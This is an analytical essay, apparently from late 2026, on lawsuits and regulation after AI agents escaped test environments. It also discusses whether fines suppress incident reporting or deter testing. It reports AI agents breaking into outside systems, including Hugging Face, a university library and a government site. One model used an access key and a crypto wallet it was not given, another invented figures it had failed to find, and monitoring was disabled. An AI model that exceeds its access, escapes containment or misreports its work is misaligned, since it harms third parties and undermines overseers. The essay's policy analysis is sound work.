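Four nonprofits sued five developers in the same San Francisco court on November 12, 2026, four days before California did. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

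Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the plaintiffs argue the companies' business practices create a public nuisance. Their complaint, by the law firm Platkin LLP, relies on near misses, lesser incidents and predictions of future harm. The incidents include an AI agent's attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got around a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. The plaintiffs also cite the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

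The court first has to decide whether these plaintiffs have standing, the right to bring the case. California's attorney general can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having suffered any harm, but since voters changed the law in 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Even a large risk of extinction that everyone shares doesn't meet that test.

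The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms AI threatens. LASST similarly says in its own case that it spent resources educating regulators and the public about the attack on Hugging Face. This argument has good precedent in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had used staff time to respond to an insurer's restrictions on referrals. The state's supreme court held that this use of staff time could count as lost money or property, provided the organisation was pursuing an existing mission and not merely preparing to sue.

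Federal courts have become stricter about which organisations can sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot gain standing, the right to bring a case, by spending money to campaign against what it opposes. The Court refused to let groups opposed to an abortion drug challenge its approval on that basis. This helps to explain why the nonprofits sued in a state court under state law.

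Even under California's rule, the four plaintiffs may not have equally strong arguments for standing. Public Citizen works on many consumer issues, so it can point to projects it set aside. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to warn about AI, and the companies will probably argue that warning the public about escaped agents is its ordinary work. LASST may face the same objection because its mission is to make AI and other technology safer. One plaintiff with standing may be enough for the case to continue.

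The size of the order the nonprofits want is another obstacle. California courts sometimes refuse injunctions under the Unfair Competition Law that would require them to settle complex economic policy or take over a regulator's job, and a judge might well decide that stopping five companies from developing new models would require that. LASST asks for a more modest order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and change what LASST calls unsafe development practices. Private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under this law, so neither lawsuit could lead to a fine.

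### Other government action

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026 that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. It has not announced any findings. Under the federal law on unfair business practices, the agency has to show that a practice "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The words "likely to cause" could cover a near miss. However, the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of that law, so a successful case would probably end in an order for the company to change its practices.

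In August, a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI about the attack, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition believes the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. The announcement refers to an experimental model that OpenAI had "released", but the model was still in testing. The difference could matter in court because consumer protection law mostly concerns what companies sell and how they describe it. The letter carries no penalty, but California went further with its own investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened it in September, served a subpoena later that month, and sued after receiving what he considered an inadequate response, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI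 Agent Attacks* (2026).

Other states have sued OpenAI over injuries to ChatGPT users and then asked for orders addressing much larger risks. Florida sued in June, accusing the company of misrepresenting the chatbot's safety and harming children. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the judge on September 28 to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November.

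*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight more states each sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. Because ChatGPT's users have been injured, these states don't have to argue about whether the law requires harm, but they will have difficulty persuading a judge that an order about self-improving models is a remedy for harm from a chatbot's dangerous advice to teenagers. Weil's formula for extra damages raises the same question of how closely the small harm and the large risk are connected.

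Australia could try to prosecute the alleged intrusions into its government websites, but its Criminal Code makes unauthorised access to restricted data an offence only if a person intends to cause the access and knows that it is unauthorised. Prosecutors there would therefore face the same problem as in the United States. An Australian court would also need a way to enforce a judgment against a company in San Francisco. No Australian authority appears to have announced a penalty.

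### Courts or legislatures

Lawsuits under existing law can start immediately, while a legislature must first write a new law, which usually applies only to later events. Bonta filed suit about four months after the attack, without needing a definition of a near miss or a new agency. By then, SB 53, which California wrote for AI, had led to no known penalty.

A lawsuit also gives the state stronger tools for obtaining documents. If OpenAI withholds relevant material during the case, a judge can order the company to produce it and impose sanctions if it refuses. These documents may eventually become public. Minnesota's lawsuit against the tobacco companies, settled in 1998, led to a public archive of tens of millions of pages. However, companies often persuade judges to keep technical documents confidential, and a court might reasonably do so for a detailed description of how agents escape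 from a sandbox.

A court decision can also guide other developers, but this can take time. Decisions by California's trial courts do not bind other courts. A binding precedent on AI and public nuisance would require a published appeals court decision, and companies often settle before a case gets that far.

The cases Bonta can cite took many years. California sued Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh in 2016, and the litigation ended in 2023, when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal. The lead paint case began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. Florida's case against OpenAI had already lost some time when a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). At the pace of the earlier cases, a final judgment about the July attack could concern models that nobody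 has used for years. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction much sooner, but only after deciding that the state will probably win or that the danger is pressing enough to justify acting before the case is decided.

Prosecutors also choose whom to sue. Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during tests, and the nonprofits blame one of the models for the false report to the Philadelphia police, yet California has sued only OpenAI. There may be good reasons for this, since OpenAI's attack was larger and the state says the company was uncooperative. But a state's economic interests can also influence the choice. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the AI industry brought $366 billion of venture capital into California in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn the state's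 budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but another attorney general might hesitate. A statute with a fixed list of events and a schedule of fines would leave less to the attorney general's judgement.

OpenAI responded to Florida that AI policies should "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". That is a fair argument for legislation but not for dropping the existing cases, because a company can support industry-wide rules and still answer for its own past conduct.

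Federal law could also override state efforts. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The same month, Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed a Federal Communications Commission inquiry into using the agency's powers to override such laws (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). Nuisance and unfair competition law would be harder to override than SB 53 because they apply to every business, not just AI developers. Congress could still pass a law that overrides them for AI developers.

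Congress may now be more likely to act, since Democrats, who stress the need for regulation, won control of it in the November 2026 elections. A federal law that required reports of escapes and fined companies for serious ones would apply to all five developers in the nonprofits' suit. But if the law only set out broad safety principles and barred states from going further, California could not bring another case like this one.

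## Whether penalties make companies hide incidents

A law that fined companies for AI escapes would depend on those companies to report them. Most near misses cause no loss to anyone outside the company, and the evidence is in the company's own logs. Fining a company for an escape therefore also penalizes it for reporting one, and critics of early penalties expect companies to disclose less.

### When reporting pays

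Suppose the fine for an escape is F, the chance that outsiders discover an unreported escape is d, and the law adds a penalty C for hiding it. A company that reports pays F. A company that keeps quiet pays F + C if someone finds out and nothing otherwise, so on average it pays d × (F + C). Reporting is cheaper only if F is less than d × (F + C), so C must be more than F × (1 − d) / d.

| Chance of discovery | Concealment penalty needed if the fine is $1 million | If the fine is $10 million |
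|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | More than $1 million | More than $10 million |
| 33 percent | More than $2 million | More than $20 million |
| 10 percent | More than $9 million | More than $90 million |
| 1 percent | More than $99 million | More than $990 million |

Evidence from 2026 suggests that d is low. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations Claude entered had not noticed until Anthropic told them, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Hugging Face noticed its intruders but could not tell whose agents they were. These were all break-ins at other companies. When an escape stays inside the developer's own network, outsiders will rarely learn of it unless an employee tells them.

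A fine is also only part of what disclosure costs. Suppose that bad publicity, lawsuits and nervous investors would cost a company $50 million once people knew about an escape. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the penalty for concealment has to exceed $450 million to make disclosure the cheaper choice, even with no fine for the escape itself. A $1 million fine raises that figure to $459 million. So the objection is weak against small fines, because companies already have a much bigger reason to keep quiet. It is far stronger against penalties in the hundreds of millions, which would do the most to deter carelessness.

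### Pilots, controllers and hospital staff

Most of the evidence that fear of punishment suppresses reports comes from aviation. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

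The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme in 1975, but soon decided that pilots would be reluctant to report to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the names, and FAA rules forbid using a report in enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

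The Aviation Safety Reporting System also offers pilots a waiver of penalties. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of some other way, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years.

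NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 8,000 a month in recent years. The increase doesn't measure the effect of the waiver, since there are more flights now, filing is easier and airlines' own schemes pass reports on. NASA warns that voluntary reports cannot show how often something happens. Pilots also report partly out of self-interest, because a report can protect them from a penalty. Michal Tamuz, who studied the system in the 1980s, found that reports rose after the FAA installed computers that automatically detected aircraft flying too close together, because the waiver was more useful to people who expected to be caught.

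Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment if they reported their own mistakes, and journalists could obtain the reports. That year parliament made the reports confidential and protected controllers from prosecution and discipline if they reported within 72 hours, except in cases such as gross negligence or substance abuse. Reports to Naviair, the air traffic service, rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new law.

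The waiver alone did not cause that sixty-fold increase. The same law also made reporting compulsory, let courts fine controllers who failed to report, and covered less serious events. Denmark had in effect set F to zero and C above zero, so the result is better evidence for the formula than for leniency in general.

A Dutch case is a rough test of whether the threat of prosecution discourages reporting. In December 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport abandoned a take-off when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Nobody was hurt, but prosecutors charged the controllers involved. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, citing an account by the Dutch controller Bert Ruitenberg, writes that controllers' incident reports then fell by half. The penalties were trivial, so the prospect of prosecution seems to have mattered more than the size of the penalty.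 But the case covers one country over a short period, and the figure comes from a controller, whose profession felt under attack.

Hospitals have had a similar experience. In the late 1990s, the US Department of Veterans Affairs introduced a system in which reports could not lead to discipline unless the act was intentionally unsafe. James Bagian, who ran the programme, and his colleagues wrote in 2001 that reports of all events had risen 30-fold and reports of close calls 900-fold. The second increase was so large mostly because staff had hardly reported close calls before.

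Some incidents go unreported for reasons other than fear. In 2012, inspectors at the US health department found that hospital staff had failed to report 86 percent of the events that harmed a sample of Medicare patients. Staff had not thought most of the unreported events needed reporting. OpenAI's managers also did not think there was anything to report after the server crash of July 2026, so immunity would not have led them to report it.

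### From individuals to companies

These people risked their careers by reporting their own mistakes. A developer risks money and reputation, and can hire lawyers to work out whether reporting is in its interest. Its incidents are also harder to hide. A controller may be the only person who knows that two aircraft came too close, while dozens of staff may know about an escape and a server may have recorded every step.

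The aviation evidence therefore applies most directly to people inside AI companies. An engineer who expects the company to blame her for a $10 million fine has the same reason to stay silent as the Dutch controllers. The law can forbid the company to discipline staff who report honest mistakes while still fining the company for its lack of safeguards. Critics would say this separation between employee and company is artificial, since managers who fear a fine will find ways to discourage reports without formally punishing anybody.

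Evidence about organisations is thinner. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its medical errors and offering compensation. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters, although malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of the period. Disclosure did not ruin the health system, even though it remained fully liable for its errors. But an injured patient usually knows that something went wrong, so d was already high, whereas a near miss leaves no injured patient to notice it.

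The FAA also lets airlines avoid fines by disclosing their own violations and correcting them at once. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor let it keep flying them, and they made 1,451 more flights. The agency proposed a $10.2 million fine a year later, around the time two of its own inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. The chance to avoid a fine led Southwest to disclose the violation, but this did not make anybody safer until the inspectors complained.

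### Charging less for a confession

Shavell and a fellow economist, Louis Kaplow, set out the standard case for rewarding self-reports in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a regulator discovers 20 percent of escapes and fines companies $10 million for each one discovered. A company that hides an escape expects to pay $2 million, so it will report if the regulator reduces the fine to $1.9 million for companies that do. The expected penalty for an escape is almost the same as before, so the discount barely weakens the incentive to prevent one. The regulator also saves the expense of investigating companies that report.

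In this model, the low fine for reported escapes deters companies from letting them happen, and the high fine for unreported escapes mainly makes companies report. If an unreported escape has a one-in-five chance of being discovered, a legislature that wanted each escape to cost a company $10 million would need a fine of more than $50 million for unreported ones. With the same chance of discovery and SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the fine for a reported escape would have to stay below $200,000.

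Kaplow and Shavell assume that wrongdoers know what they did. A developer with millions of unread transcripts may not know, and the discount for reporting gives it little reason to look. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its logs contain an escape. If it doesn't look, its expected penalty is half of $2 million, or $1 million. If it looks and reports what it finds, the expected penalty is half of $1.9 million, or $950,000, plus the cost of the search. Looking saves money only if the search costs less than $50,000. To make a $600,000 search worthwhile, the regulator would have to cut the fine for reporters below $800,000.

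Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico analysed this problem in *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000). Companies need one incentive to comply with the rules and another to check whether they are complying, and the usual remedies do not supply both. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that fines can supply both if the amount depends on how much effort the company put into checking. They also consider substitutes, such as basing the fine on how the violation came to light, because regulators often cannot observe that effort.

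The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already adopted a similar approach in 1995. Its audit policy waives the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of a violation if a company finds the problem through systematic checks, discloses it promptly (now within 21 days), corrects it and meets several other conditions. A company that meets every condition except systematic checking gets a 75 percent reduction in that part of the fine. The EPA can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy does not cover violations that caused serious actual harm, or those disclosed only after the government or a private plaintiff was already pursuing them.

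In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed under this policy with those that the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor and tended to involve reporting and record-keeping more than pollution. Companies that audit themselves may have only small problems left, or they may disclose the small ones and hide the rest. The data don't show which explanation is right, but an AI regulator offering a similar discount should expect many reports of minor incidents, such as an agent opening the wrong folder.

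Other research on the EPA policy is more encouraging. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that companies were more likely to disclose violations after inspections or enforcement action, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest claim that penalties make companies hide incidents. In a later study, they found that companies that disclosed went on to improve their environmental performance. However, the policy offered these companies lower penalties for disclosing, and inspectors could plausibly have found the violations anyway.

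Leniency for cartel members is the other well-known success. In 1993 the US Justice Department guaranteed that the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess would not be prosecuted if no investigation had begun, and applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Each member fears that another will confess first. A developer whose AI agents escape has no accomplice to fear, though an outside testing partner might create similar pressure.

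### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's review is the best evidence that a company will look for its own accidents. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that ran the tests, knew that the test machines had internet access until Anthropic began the additional monitoring that led to the discovery. According to Hamit, Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on July 23, found all three incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. Three days later it published its account and encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

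Anthropic also kept looking. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports a far larger search that identified four cybersecurity tests, all built by the same partner, in which models had reached the open internet. Under rules like the EPA's, Anthropic would have a strong claim to a waiver because it found the problem through systematic checks and disclosed it before any outsider had traced it.

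OpenAI would have a weaker claim to a reduced penalty for the Hugging Face attack. It came forward five days after the victim had announced the breach and gone to the police, when the chance of discovery was already high. A reduction at that point would have yielded little information.

Outsiders were also the first to disclose an incident in which agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, the German website mentioned in California's complaint. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the story on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. OpenAI promised a framework for such disclosures within weeks.

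OpenAI published the framework on September 16. AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) reports that the framework covers every stage from development to public use, and that an incident qualifies even if it harmed nobody and was not part of a pattern. The framework therefore includes near misses, and it is broader than any of the laws in force. But Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, points out that it is voluntary, so OpenAI can still keep incidents to itself. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

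The first six reports show how slow disclosure can be without a deadline. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered each one. OpenAI found at least two of them on May 25, nearly four months before it published them. In one, a model used an exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures it had failed to find. None of the six had significant consequences, and probably none would have triggered the 15-day deadline in California's law.

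Later reports were delayed for a different reason. By October 16, OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The four most recently listed all happened in June, and OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet it had not been given and spent money from it to finish a task. In another, which OpenAI rated critical, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. No reporting deadline would have produced those three reports in June, because OpenAI had not yet read its logs.

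California's complaint suggests a much wider gap between public and private knowledge. If the state's figures are right, the 27 incidents OpenAI had published by November 16, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, were at most about a third of the 80 or more it had reported to investigators. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the total reported to investigators also exceeds what outside researchers had found independently.

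The gap may show deception, as the state argues, or it may reflect a backlog. Știrile ProTV's *53 de imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT, divulgate de agenții OpenAI*, relaying the Guardian, reports that a person familiar with the matter put the number OpenAI had identified at about two dozen in mid-September, and that it kept rising as staff worked through the logs. OpenAI said the review would take months and that it had notified dozens of outside parties. The two totals may also count different kinds of events. A court could resolve much of this by comparing the date OpenAI understood each incident with the date it published it.

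On either reading, OpenAI told investigators more than it told the public, and it did so after a state had begun demanding documents. That fits the formula, because hiding something from an investigator with a subpoena is riskier than leaving it off a web page.

All these disclosures came before any court or regulator had penalised anyone, so they cannot show how companies behave under a penalty. But they do show that companies will publish embarrassing incidents without immunity, at least when a rival has just done so or outsiders are close to exposing them. Anthropic is the main exception to the condition about outsiders, and it had something to gain from looking more careful than OpenAI. Nobody can count the companies that searched, found something and kept quiet, because from outside they look the same as companies with nothing to find.

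California's lawsuit may provide a better test. The complaint relies partly on what OpenAI published about itself. According to an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, it cites the October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a research report, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Lawyers at other developers will have noticed that a safety paper can be cited in a lawsuit against the company that published it. If OpenAI adds nothing to its incident page after November, critics will blame the suit, though better safeguards could also be the reason.

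### Designs that try to keep reports coming

Reduced fines for prompt reports follow from Kaplow and Shavell. They give up some punishment, and the discount has to be very large when discovery is unlikely. If a hidden escape has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, the fine for reporting it must be less than a tenth of the fine for hiding it. A politician would struggle to defend a 90 percent reduction for a company whose agents had just entered a hospital's network. Restricting the discount to incidents that no outsider has yet found, as the EPA does, avoids rewarding companies that report only after they are caught. A company that had searched for incidents would need an even larger discount to cover the cost of the search.

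A second option is to send reports to a body that cannot punish, as the FAA did by having reports sent to NASA. American state laws mostly don't separate reporting from enforcement that fully. In Illinois, the Attorney General enforces the law and also receives the reports, and California's emergency services office can pass them to other state agencies. In Europe, The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that reports under the code of practice go to the AI Office and national authorities, not the public. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which imposes the fines.

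If incident reports are kept separate from enforcement, the enforcer may never hear about a dangerous company. It would also be hard to keep reports anonymous. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and a report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board would reveal who wrote it even after careful editing. Wei and Heim warn that one system rarely serves both learning and punishment, which supports having two channels, but the learning channel would need to protect reporters legally because it can't offer them anonymity.

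The law could provide that protection by barring the use of reports as evidence. American law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits. Such a rule usually covers the report and not the underlying facts, so a prosecutor could still obtain the server logs and question the engineers. Victims could still sue, but they would lose the quickest proof of what happened. A broader rule, covering everything investigators learned because of the report, would let a company keep out the worst evidence against it by reporting that evidence first.

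The effect also depends on who receives the report. If the rule protected confidential reports to a regulator but not public ones, a lawyer would advise OpenAI to tell the regulator everything and take down its incident page. Gaps like the one between 27 and 80 would become normal. Other developers can learn from the page now, but they would then have to rely on whatever summary the regulator chose to publish. A legislature could extend the protection to public accounts that match the confidential report, although the state's misrepresentation case against OpenAI shows why prosecutors would resist.

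The law could instead penalise only concealment. Davis-Besse's operator paid far more for misleading the regulator than for the danger itself, and SB 53 already has this structure for loss of control. With no fine for the event, an honest company risks only publicity and private lawsuits. However, such a law would not directly deter careless testing, even if agents escaped repeatedly. It would also require proof that the company knew about the incident. A developer that never reads its logs can't knowingly conceal what they show, so the law would also have to require developers to monitor tests and keep records.

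Whistleblower protection can raise d, the chance that the authorities find out. If 20 employees know about an escape and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 18 percent. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance of at least one report would be about 64 percent. With a $1 million fine for the escape, the penalty needed to deter concealment would fall from about $4.5 million to about $560,000, which is within SB 53's cap. Other harm to the company from publicity would still raise the penalty needed, and employees' decisions aren't independent, since close colleagues tend to speak up or stay silent together.

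Developers also have their own policies. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, lists retaliation as misconduct and encourages staff to report even when they are unsure whether something qualifies. California nevertheless accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. No court has tested that allegation, but it shows the weakness of relying on an employer to enforce a policy against itself. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who noticed agents passing notes through a software server might not be covered.

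Wider protection has drawbacks. Employees might reveal trade secrets or the details of an unpatched flaw, and managers who distrust their staff may tell fewer people about an escape, so fewer could report it. Confidential reporting to a technically competent agency reduces the first problem but not the second. Protection also doesn't help when employees see an incident but misunderstand it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

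## Whether penalties deter useful development and testing

Even if companies reported every escape, an early penalty could do harm by stopping work that was worth its risks. Economists call this over-deterrence. If the fine for a stray rock is high enough, the blasting contractor stops blasting and the town doesn't get its road. Critics of early penalties expect something similar in AI, though they disagree about what would be lost.

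### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose an AI system that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases would be worth $500 million after costs, and assume for now that the developer receives all of it. The system also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so its expected harm is $100 million, which is $400 million less than its value. The developer pays for that risk through early penalties, so someone has to estimate it.

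| True expected harm | Expected penalty | Developer's decision | Effect on everyone combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | Release | $400 million gain |
| $100 million | $300 million (three times too high) | Release | $400 million gain |
| $100 million | $1 billion (ten times too high) | Drop the project | The $400 million gain is lost |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Drop the project | A $500 million loss is avoided |
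| $1 billion | $100 million (ten times too low) | Release | $500 million loss |

Opponents of early penalties worry about the third row, while supporters worry about the last. Even in the second row, the developer may waste money. A safeguard that costs $120 million and halves the risk prevents only $50 million of expected harm, so it is not worth buying. But a developer facing $300 million in expected penalties would buy it, because it would cut those penalties by $150 million.

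Penalties could end up too high or too low, because hindsight bias probably raises juries' estimates while a company's limited assets hold down what it pays. Weil points out that random errors in jury awards average out, which partly eases the concern because a developer decides whether to go ahead before it knows which jury it will face. But averaging doesn't help when an official publishes an estimate in advance that is ten times too high, because the developer then knows what it will owe and drops the project.

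The concern about deterring useful work applies to the extra damages Weil proposes and perhaps to the largest European fines, which at 3 percent of revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. It doesn't apply to a $1 million fine under California's SB 53, which would not stop a $500 million project.

### Benefits that the developer does not collect

Now suppose the developer receives only $100 million of the $500 million, because most of the benefit goes to patients and hospitals, and the expected harm is $200 million. The system would produce an expected net gain of $300 million overall. But a developer that has to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $100 million, so it drops the project even though the risk estimate is correct.

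Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, noted that strict liability could deter a careful developer from releasing a useful system that it would release under negligence. They also saw advantages in strict liability, and left the best mix of the two rules for further study.

Weil replied that governments should reward developers directly for benefits to other people, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the example, a subsidy of more than $100 million would make the release worthwhile again. Congress already spends billions on AI subsidies, and he regards letting developers impose risks on others as a further, poorly targeted subsidy. He also expects the threat of liability mostly to push developers towards safer methods, if they can reduce the risks without losing much of the benefit.

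Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, answered in 2026 that a subsidy would affect whether a company develops a model but not how the model behaves. He gives the example of a user who asks about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever somebody uses the answer for self-harm, it will train the model to say very little, and a general subsidy won't change that because the developer receives it whatever the model says. Only a subsidy tied to particular kinds of answer would help, and he doubts that any legislature will write one. He argues that negligence law already lets judges dismiss weak claims early or rule that a company owed no duty.

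This argument is strong for what models tell their users but weaker for escapes. Nobody outside OpenAI benefited when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a penalty for the break-in gives the company no reason to make its models less helpful to doctors. Ramakrishnan himself would relax the negligence rules when a model does something closely resembling a serious crime, so that a jury could infer carelessness from the model's behaviour without further proof. He and Weil therefore hold similar positions on an agent that steals credentials, although Ramakrishnan's rule would still let the developer show that it had been careful.

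### Evidence from other industries

The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) lists COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and social media as innovations that had legal protection from lawsuits. This protection may have helped them succeed, but governments may also give it to technologies that already look promising. American nuclear power has had a liability cap since 1957 and stagnated anyway, though Weil blames regulation for that.

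Statistical evidence is more mixed. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that average liability costs increased large American manufacturers' research spending, relative to company size, by 15 percent. At very high liability costs, the effect turned negative. The study compared companies at a single point in time, so part of the link may arise because innovative companies attract more claims.

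The best evidence of a chilling effect comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, and its patients sued DuPont, the much richer company that had supplied the plastic. Makers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Large suppliers earned little from implants and began to withdraw their materials from implant makers of every kind. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), a draft of a study published in 2022, compares patents for implants other than jaw and breast implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others.

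The suppliers' own patenting did not fall. The economists estimated that the missing implants cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the value of any injuries avoided. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

Liability did damage in this case because it fell on companies with a great deal to lose and little to gain. The nearest equivalent in AI might be an outside organisation that tests models for a fee, such as Irregular, which ran Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. If such an organisation were liable for a possible catastrophe, it would have good reason to stop testing.

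In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit over one of its products, it was about 40 percent less likely to seek approval for a new product in the same category. Competitors in that category also held back, though less. Other categories were unaffected, patenting did not slow, and new products returned soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer.

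The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, which suggests a quick fine of known size would cause less delay than a long case over extra damages. Lawyers also advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation, because the claimant may use the change as evidence that the original was defective. An AI developer could hesitate to rebuild its test environment for the same reason, although OpenAI and Anthropic tightened theirs in 2026 and said so publicly.

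These studies concern companies that owed money to injured patients. No comparable study covers penalties for accidents that injured nobody.

### Would developers test less?

Most of the escapes of 2026 happened during tests of how dangerous the models were, so a penalty might discourage the work that reveals the danger. The July intrusions were informative because, according to Anthropic, its ordinary checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe.

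The company's response gives some idea of what developers do after an escape. It stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, reports that internal and external tests had resumed after a gap of less than six weeks. The company also paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, and some were still waiting for review. It admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. During the pause it built a program that detects a model trying to escape, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

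Anthropic therefore resumed testing with better isolation, without being penalized. Its experience also shows that escapes interrupt testing even without a penalty. If a penalty prevented some escapes, developers might do more testing over a year.

Whether a penalty deters useful testing depends on what the test is worth to the developer. Suppose proper isolation costs $2 million and prevents all escapes, while a test without it has a 1 percent chance of an escape. Suppose also that one test is worth $5 million to the developer. Another is worth only $1 million, perhaps because its results mainly help the public.

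| Penalty for an escape | Test worth $5 million | Test worth $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Runs without isolation | Runs without isolation |
| $150 million | Runs without isolation | Does not run |
| $500 million | Runs in isolation | Does not run |

At $150 million, the expected penalty is $1.5 million. That is enough to stop the less valuable test but less than the cost of isolating the more valuable one, so the penalty eliminates one test without making the other any safer. A fine for failing to isolate a test would work better. If an auditor had a 50 percent chance of noticing the failure, a fine of just over $4 million would persuade the developer to isolate the more valuable test, whereas a fine that depends on an escape would have to exceed $200 million. The developer would still drop the less valuable test unless the law required it before release or somebody else paid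 for the isolation.

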